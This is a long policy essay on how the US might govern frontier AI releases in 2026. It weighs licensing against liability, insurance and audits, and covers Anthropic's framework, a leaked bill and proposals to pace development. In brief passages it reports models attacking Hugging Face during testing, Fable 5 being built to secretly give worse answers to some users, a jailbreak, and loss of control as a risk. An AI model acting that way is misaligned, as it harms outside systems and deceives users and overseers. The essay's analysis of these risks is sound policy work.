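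Sacks's other objection is that licensing would centralize power. He wrote in August that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". On the *All-In* podcast in March, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he called it "excessively heavy-handed" to make companies go to Washington for permission to release models or sell advanced chips abroad. An office that can refuse a model decides what everyone else may use, and a president could use that power against a company he disliked. A faster or better-funded agency would not remove this danger, so this objection is more serious than the one about queues.

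But the objection applies equally to power that officials exercise without a licensing law. Krishnan told the Financial Times that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". A week earlier, officials had been approving customers for early access to GPT-5.6 without published criteria. A statute could give the government a stronger veto than it has now, but it could also limit how officials use that veto.

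Kahn reports that Amodei responded to the charge of centralisation by arguing that AI concentrates economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing hardware. Amodei thought open models solved only part of the problem, since people need hardware to run them too.

Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI, a quip he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Kahn concedes that California's law on frontier AI has made this less true. He points out that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

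These examples answer the claim that regulation destroys competition, but most don't involve approving each new product. A restaurant needs a permit for its premises and can then change the menu at will. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall later. Airliners are a closer parallel, because a manufacturer must have a new design certified before airlines can carry passengers in it. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official interviewed for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), proposed judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes. Aviation shows that an industry can operate with approval before use. But an airliner stays in service for decades and a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a review of the same length would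 take up far more of the model's useful life.

### Liability in place of a licence

In September, Sacks responded to Amodei's essay on slowing down with an alternative to regulatory approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it, and that an antitrust exemption would let them form a cartel. He also told them to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline them.

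American law allows regulatory approval either to replace liability or to coexist with it, though the word "supersedes" implies only the first. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that people injured by a medical device could not bring most state-law claims if the FDA had given the device full approval before sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over an inadequate warning on a medicine whose label the FDA had approved. The rulings differed largely because of what Congress had written in the statute. A licensing law for AI could state that approval gives a developer no protection in court, in which case Sacks's objection would not apply.

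Sacks has an unlikely ally on liability in Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She argued on 13 September that AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe technology. 凤凰网 reports that Sacks said he agreed. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) describes her as calling for enforcement of existing laws. Her agreement with Sacks does not go much further. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that three weeks later she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI.

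Liability deters harm because a company that expects to pay for every injury its product causes will spend a dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. No official has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, because the company, which knows its product best, makes that judgement and can change it as soon as it learns something new. Liability also covers dangers that pre-release testing would have missed.

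Liability only works if the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the developer owns, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A $50 million safety programme that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million. It would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $10 million, so a developer that thought only about its own money would not buy it.

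Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI that gives legal help, cites the economist Steven Shavell for the general principle that those who cannot pay in full will disregard any liability above their assets. The problem shrinks as a company grows. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company of that size could in principle pay $100 billion. But a valuation is mostly a forecast of profits, and it would fall sharply after a catastrophe, when victims would need the money. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on the richest developers and much less on a small company or a group that gives away an open-weight model, even if the model is just as capable.

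Criminal law avoids this limit, since an executive can go to prison whether or not the company can pay. But prosecutors must usually prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the accused intended the harm, knew of it or recklessly ignored it. Computer-crime laws can readily be used against a hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, but can be used against the model's developer only in unusual cases.

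Market pressure protects customers better than it protects outsiders. A developer whose model deletes its customers' files will lose customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates such product accidents from accidents that hurt outsiders, and argues that market forces reinforce liability mainly for product accidents. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer, and the criminal may be satisfied with the product.

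Companies sometimes take safety measures voluntarily. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and, Kahn reports, kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added new controls. It did this without a licensing law, which supports Sacks's argument. But the pause followed an embarrassing public failure, and competition normally discourages such pauses. Huamani and Chan note that rivalry has driven some of the industry's leaps and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. Trout adds that safety research is expensive upfront and benefits rivals who did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

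### Proving who caused the harm

A victim also has to show that the model caused the loss. Many victims of a cyberattack will never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. If they do find out, the developer will argue that the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

In an American civil case, the claimant must normally show that her account is more likely true than not. Suppose that 10 of every 100 attacks succeed without a model and 15 succeed with one. The model is responsible for five of the 15 successful attacks, but nobody can tell which five. For any one victim, the chance that the attack succeeded because of the model is only one in three, so in principle all 15 victims lose their cases and the developer pays nothing. A developer can escape liability for increasing harm if its model less than doubles the attackers' success rate.

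Courts are also often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a criminal does with its product. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March, goes further in the manufacturer's favour. It proposes that states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Misuse by third parties is the danger that officials have worried about most since Mythos, and product liability in the United States is mainly state law. If Congress adopted a broad version of this proposal, it would remove much of the liability that Sacks offers as a substitute for a licence.

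The proposal may be narrower than that. It would let states enforce their general laws against developers, including consumer protection laws, and the word "penalize" might refer only to fines. The law firm blog Alston Privacy considers the proposal's reach unclear. The same document recommends that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. DHInsights, a health technology publication, notes that those regulators would take on more work without new legal authority or dedicated funding.

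Lawsuits are also slow to produce general rules. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of American tort cases, which are civil claims for injury or loss, end in dismissal or settlement, so developers learn little about what a court would expect of them. Ball also recalls that by the 1980s uncertainty about liability had alarmed insurers so much that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get cover. Liability can keep a useful product off the market too, and a company deciding whether to launch may fear a jury more than a regulator whose decisions are easier to predict.

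The European Union has made some of these claims easier to bring. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when it isn't part of a machine. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once she shows that it is likely. The court may also order the company to disclose evidence.

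Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, with liability in place of an approval process. The resemblance is only partial, because the EU applies the directive alongside its AI Act, which imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable models before any harm occurs. The directive also covers a limited range of losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged personal property and lost data, but a hospital or a bank cannot use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack, and it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

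### Repairing liability

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make liability work for harms that a company could not afford. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts should add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that is related to a much larger one. Suppose the model in the earlier example has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind as the $100 billion disaster. Punitive damages of $2 billion for the minor accident would give the company an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. The remedy depends on such minor accidents being fairly common, because if the chance were only 10%, the damages would have to be $10 billion and the company would again be unable to pay.

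*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises other doubts about using punitive damages this way. Judges and juries would have to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a catastrophe that has never occurred, and the resulting awards would give developers a very noisy signal about what to fix. Such a novel use might also violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The paper proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they pose, though it acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

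A related proposal copies the liability rules for nuclear power. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends making the developer alone strictly liable for the worst AI accidents, up to a cap, and requiring it to insure against that liability. The cap keeps the risk small enough for insurers to accept, but it should be well above what the company could pay alone. If the 1% in the example is an annual chance and the law required the company to carry $20 billion of cover, a premium that reflected the risk would be at least $200 million a year. The $50 million safety programme would now cut the premium by about $100 million, so the company would have a good reason to pay for it.

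That result depends on the insurer noticing the improvement. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may become more careless unless the insurer inspects its work or adjusts the price. Trout argued in a 2025 paper that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. For frontier AI, the paper recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. Pricing is also a serious difficulty, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

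Compulsory insurance would also bring back something like a licence, because an insurer could stop a release by refusing to cover the developer. The insurer has better-balanced incentives than the official described earlier, since it loses a premium when it refuses a safe model and pays a claim when it accepts a dangerous one. But Trout expects the insurer to be a monopolist, and anyone who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise should be uneasy about letting one insurer decide which models can be released.

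### Transparency and audits

In his Bloomberg interview of 14 September, Sacks endorsed transparency and audit standards, the only form of new regulation he has offered to accept. He meant audits by independent auditors with no cosy ties to any AI company. 凤凰网 adds that members of Congress from both parties had begun moving towards such standards.

Three weeks earlier, Sacks had sounded much more suspicious. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary standards could become the "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" and put open models at a disadvantage. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join, and it can fine or expel them. The two statements are compatible if Sacks accepts auditors who report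 what they find but objects to a body that can bar a company from the market. In practice, audits can easily keep a company out of the market too, because once large customers or insurers insist on a clean audit, a developer that fails one may be unable to sell its model even though the law permits it.

Audits would also make liability more effective. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court needs to know what the developer tested and what it found, which victims cannot easily discover themselves. Insurers need the same information to set premiums. These benefits depend on auditors being independent, as Sacks demands, and he has already questioned whether METR, one of the best-known outside evaluators of AI models, is independent enough. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would be checking.

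## The argument for letting government block a release

Supporters of a veto concede a good deal to Sacks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs and that their rules are often "both ineffective and burdensome". On safety, he had until then mainly asked legislators to require public disclosure, because he expected laws written before the risks took shape to create paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now wants government to be able to block the release of a frontier model because he thinks the risks have arrived. His allies add that some of the possible harms would be too large to repair afterwards.

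### Harms that nobody can correct afterwards

Correcting mistakes after release works when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it. If a faulty model costs its users $100 million a day and the developer withdraws it after a week, the damage ends at $700 million. Withdrawing a model would not end an epidemic started with its help. Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a released pathogen copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small breach can grow without further effort by the attacker. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the permanent loss of control over the future as another mistake that nobody could undo.

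How much delay this justifies depends on the chance of disaster. The model in the earlier example would bring the public $10 billion of benefits in its first year and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A 30-day review would postpone about $0.8 billion of benefits. If it caught nine in ten dangerous models, it would prevent $0.9 billion of expected harm and roughly break even. With a 5% chance of disaster, the same review would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm. The case for a veto therefore requires a short review, a serious chance of disaster or a much larger disaster. An irreversible disaster could be that large, since a society that had lost control of its future could not make up the loss with the profits from later models.

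Market pressure offers little protection here, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, and a company that waits alone can lose business. Suppose two rivals would both like another month of testing. If only one waits, the other takes its customers, so each has a reason to release early whatever its rival does. A rule that binds both removes that reason, because neither loses customers to the other when both wait. Some of the people building the models have asked for this kind of government help. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the United States for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

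### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its framework with Amodei's essay on 10 June 2026, the day after it released Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce Department's directive. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The obligations would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. But the revenue and spending thresholds exclude small companies however capable their models are, and critics dispute whom this favours. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, so it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may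 eventually make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The scheme would not cover fraud, discrimination or job losses. A developer would publish its test results when it released a markedly more capable model, report on its overall risks every six months, and tell the agency about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

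Outsiders would then check the developer's work. Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start working with at least one qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, or eventually do the evaluations itself.

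Anthropic offers several designs for the power to block releases and does not choose between them. In the main one, the agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or bar the company from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the company restrict a model already in use.

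The optional safeguards are meant to keep this power narrow. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy, forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Under these rules, the agency could not have sent Anthropic a letter as vague as the one of 12 June, because it would have had to identify one of the listed violations.

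This gives the agency a veto without requiring a licence before release. The developer can launch a model and publish the test results at the same time, and the agency steps in only if it finds a violation. The queue that Sacks predicted for a "DMV for AI" would therefore not form at the agency, but it could still form at the evaluators, since there are few of them and a rushed evaluation is itself a violation.

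Under Anthropic's proposal, civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue. A fixed fine of $10 million would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $50 billion, whereas a fine of 1% of revenue would cost it $500 million. Anthropic does not propose a percentage, so it is unclear how strong the deterrent would be. A company that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity and no presumption in its favour under state liability law. Sacks's complaint in September about an approval process that "supersedes product liability" therefore does not apply to this proposal, in which Anthropic had ruled that out three months earlier.

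Anthropic says that it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others, that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and that there is "much room for debate" over how to block a model without giving regulators too much power. It would let lawmakers begin with a lighter version and tighten it later. Drawing on the company's own voluntary safety policy, Amodei warns that when a developer commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Such a list would be harder to correct in law, because a company can rewrite its own policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

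### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical tests and audits, and the power to block or reverse a release that falls short. But in the same essay, he complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he proposes ways to speed this up. He treats AI differently because its dangers are new and appear quickly, while AI may make medicines safer and more predictable.

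The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates both halves of his proposal. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and in March 2019 the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Advance approval had failed, partly because the FAA relied on the company it was checking, but the power to reverse it prevented further deaths. However, a regulator can ground an aircraft because it knows where every one is. It could similarly shut down a model that runs on the developer's computers, but not an open-weight model.

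The comparison is weakest on testing. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a published standard, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will escape its developer's control. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) observes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's progress towards improving itself, and that even the methods for measuring cyber and biological capabilities are unsettled. She was criticizing a plan by OpenAI, but Anthropic's framework relies on many of the same measurements.

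A test that is too unreliable to certify a model as safe can still give officials good reason to block one. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 2% of the safe ones. A model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is half the original risk. A model that fails has about a 20% chance, which is 20 times the original risk. Officials would have good reason to stop a model that failed and look more closely, but they would have to release most of the models they stopped, because four out of five would be harmless.

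Anthropic's reply to the measurement problem is that its proposed agency would act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk and would not have to certify that any model was safe. This makes imperfect tests tolerable, but it would also let through the dangerous models that the tests miss.

### A test without a veto, and a ban

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. It would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release, which goes further than the June executive order. But CAISI could not block a release whatever it found, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The deadline answers Sacks's worry about queues, since an understaffed office could not delay a release, but the public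 would then lose the protection of a completed evaluation.

OpenAI's plan would also replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state rules in a day, while the methods and institutions meant to replace them would take years to build. OpenAI would keep developers liable for the worst harms, without a blanket exemption. Khan thinks this liability would give the other duties consequences, but objects that OpenAI states it as a single principle without working out a standard.

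Some members of Congress would go much further than either company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, described the bill as outlawing superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pausing advanced development and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Anthropic's plan would let a developer correct a fault and try again, whereas no test result would make a superintelligent system legal under the bill. A ban follows logically if the worst outcome is irreversible and no test can rule it out, but this one depends on its list of traits, which has to catch future dangers without forbidding useful models. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI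 that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which hurt the company's standing with its allies. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

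Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned in June against letting companies shop for evaluators in this way.

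The word "imminent" would probably have done the most to weaken the power. If a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, the harm comes when some unknown person decides to use it, perhaps a year later. The Commerce Department might have strong evidence of the capability but no evidence of an attack in preparation. A court that took the word literally would have to refuse the request, and an order issued after an attack would come too late.

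Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would also rewrite the section overriding state laws, and explained that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit state regulation.

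Cimino compared the court procedure to how American law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because those dangers are of an ordinary size. When a mistake may be permanent, he argued, officials should use a formal mechanism to take the model down first and argue about it later, and the company should be able to challenge the action quickly. He pointed out that the government had already taken down Fable 5 without such a mechanism. A temporary order that lapses unless a court confirms it would satisfy both positions, and Anthropic had listed that option in June. The company left itself open to suspicion by circulating a version that was easier on developers than the one it had published, and Mowshowitz accused it of putting its business interests first.

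### Slowing the whole industry

Letting government block individual models does not slow the race to build them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the September essay that Trump dismissed as part of a hoax, proposes three steps to address the race itself. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how things go wrong, and he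 thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would do the same. The agreement between companies is legally harder. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver.

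Some people who share his fears criticized the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that was winning. An agreed slowdown might have preserved Anthropic's lead just before its stock market listing. A law would avoid this difficulty, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. In his next essay, Amodei moved some way towards the critics. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public.

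### Danger before release

The June framework and OpenAI's blueprint both focus on a model's release, but some of the danger comes earlier. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, its developer can use it to build a stronger one, and a model under test can attack outside systems, as OpenAI's apparently did in July. A check at release would miss all of this. It could even make matters worse, because a company that cannot sell its best model may keep it for its own research, where outsiders see less of it.

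Anthropic had only partly dealt with this problem in June. Its framework would require companies to secure unreleased models against theft and to describe the risks of any that were substantially more dangerous than their public ones. But the proposed remedies applied to deployment and did not include stopping a training run.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the proposal on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a "well-defined administrative process", as quoted by Stanton. The phrase suggests that an agency would decide, which is closer to what critics of the leaked bill had wanted. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.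 Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) describes a further rule that would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities.

Letting government stop a training run answers the objection about internal use, but it strengthens Sacks's charge of centralisation, because an official with that power also controls what a company may try to discover. Enforcement would need inspectors inside the laboratories, a role the embedded evaluators are meant to fill.

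Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

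These measures count against the claim that no company can wait alone without falling too far behind. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's trading is little evidence of how much falling behind would hurt the company. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. But Amodei calls the steps experiments, Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, and only legislation would bind its rivals. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

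## The view that the dangers are real but a licence is the wrong tool

Dean Ball agrees with Amodei that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but he wants private auditors to check the companies that build them and government to check the auditors. He set out this view in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. There he called OpenAI his "future (but still not current) employer" and said the company had not endorsed the proposal. OpenAI would have to submit to these audits, and it could also gain protection from lawsuits. The plan predates the job, since Ball published its core in April 2025.

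### A lullaby and an unwritten licence

Ball wrote that "administration officials, prominent external allies, and others" had spent the previous year "singing a lullaby about the risks of frontier AI". His example was a draft executive order, leaked about seven months earlier, that called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". He did not name the people he was criticising, and he apologised for not having opposed their advice more forcefully when he worked in the White House. The investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry were blaming the government's sudden severity on the people who had warned of the danger. Ball replied that the warnings had been meant to give officials time to prepare so that they would not overreact.

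He had also said, when Trump signed the June order, that its voluntary testing programme would work as an unacknowledged licence. By the end of the month he thought events had proved him right, and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. He predicted that they would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He was wrong about that, as both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release by mid-July, weeks before the framework was ready. His complaint has held up better, because the next developer could not learn from either release what it would have to do, and the framework is still secret.

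Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, from the same month, compares this unfavourably with the FDA. When the FDA refuses a drug, it must explain in writing which of the reasons listed in a statute apply, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he thinks such procedures stop politicians' tempers from influencing technical decisions.

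He gives an example of each kind of decision. Anthropic at first designed Fable 5 to secretly give worse answers to people who wanted help with frontier AI research, but dropped this after an outcry. Politicians can judge whether that was fair without running any tests. The severity of a jailbreak is a technical matter, and in June officials with little expertise and a grudge against the company had to assess one within days. Ball takes this division from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who would let the public decide how much risk to tolerate and have specialist bodies work out how to stay within that limit. The two kinds of question are harder to separate in practice. An expert can say what a jailbreak lets people do, but deciding whether that justifies switching off a product used by millions also requires judging how much risk is acceptable.

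### Why a model is hard to license

Ball's first technical objection is that models change quickly. He notes in his 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that developers already update their models almost weekly. If researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release, a model might change by the hour and differ between users, so the version an examiner had approved would no longer exist.

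The computation needed for a given ability also falls quickly. The paper puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 400% a year, so each year developers get five times as much from each operation. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 after a year and 4 × 10^24 after two, far below a threshold fixed at 10^26. Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem, because small companies can eventually cross the same threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Ball would therefore regulate the company, including its unreleased models, research practices and internal controls.

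That would also cover models used inside the laboratory for AI research, and the leading developers plan to devote much of their computing power to such research. Amodei's November proposal also addresses this concern, so the concern is an argument only against a licence that applies at release.

Ball also argues that developers can't perfect their safeguards before launch. He found Fable 5's restrictions too severe in places but thought it prudent to start with too much caution, since Anthropic could then have loosened them safely by watching how large numbers of people used the model. The June jailbreak partly supports him, because officials learned of it only days after the launch, when Anthropic had finished its own checks. But attackers also learn from a public release. Gradual release is safest when early failures are small and the developer can still withdraw the model, which isn't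 possible with open-weight models.

His last objection, like Sacks's, is that narrow access concentrates power. The few organisations allowed to use the best models will mostly be powerful already, including the federal government. He adds, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that a country gains economically from a general-purpose technology only once its use has spread widely. He also thinks delay cuts into the few months in which a new model earns most of its money. These points count heavily against a long restricted preview like the one officials requested for GPT-5.6, but less against a 30-day review that ends in general release.

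### Plans, auditors and rewards

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Ball's alternative to a licence would start by turning these state laws into a federal one. Auditors would then check whether each company follows its framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. A federal agency or council would license the auditors, much as governments license accountants. There could be several auditors, perhaps one specialising in cyberattacks and another in biology.

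He prefers private auditors because they could pay staff far more than the civil service does and buy computing power quickly. Foreign governments and bodies such as the European Union might also accept their audits, which could spare American companies some duplicate checks. He has a low opinion of the government's present capacity. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment, and that he himself knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Congress could fix some of this with money and special hiring rules, so this criticism is a stronger argument against relying on CAISI now than against ever having a public examiner.

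Finally, the 2025 paper proposes making certification voluntary and encouraging companies to take part by offering a safe harbour, meaning immunity from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing a model. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate the victims of telephone fraud. A developer would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would never cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over an incident like July's attack on Hugging Face.

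Immunity is weakest as a reward for certification when the potential harm is catastrophic, because a developer that could not pay the damages anyway gains little from being shielded from them. Such a developer might still want certification to avoid smaller lawsuits or to reassure customers. Victims of misuse would also lose the right to sue a certified developer that had been merely careless. The paper proposes a compromise in which immunity applies only below some level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that level, a court would either presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise, or give the developer no protection.

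By June 2026 Ball was open to other incentives. Government could buy only from certified companies, and insurers and large customers might insist on certification anyway. He also suggested that government could require the largest developers to hold a certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". That would license the company instead of the model, and losing the certificate would be worse for the company than having one product refused.

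### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

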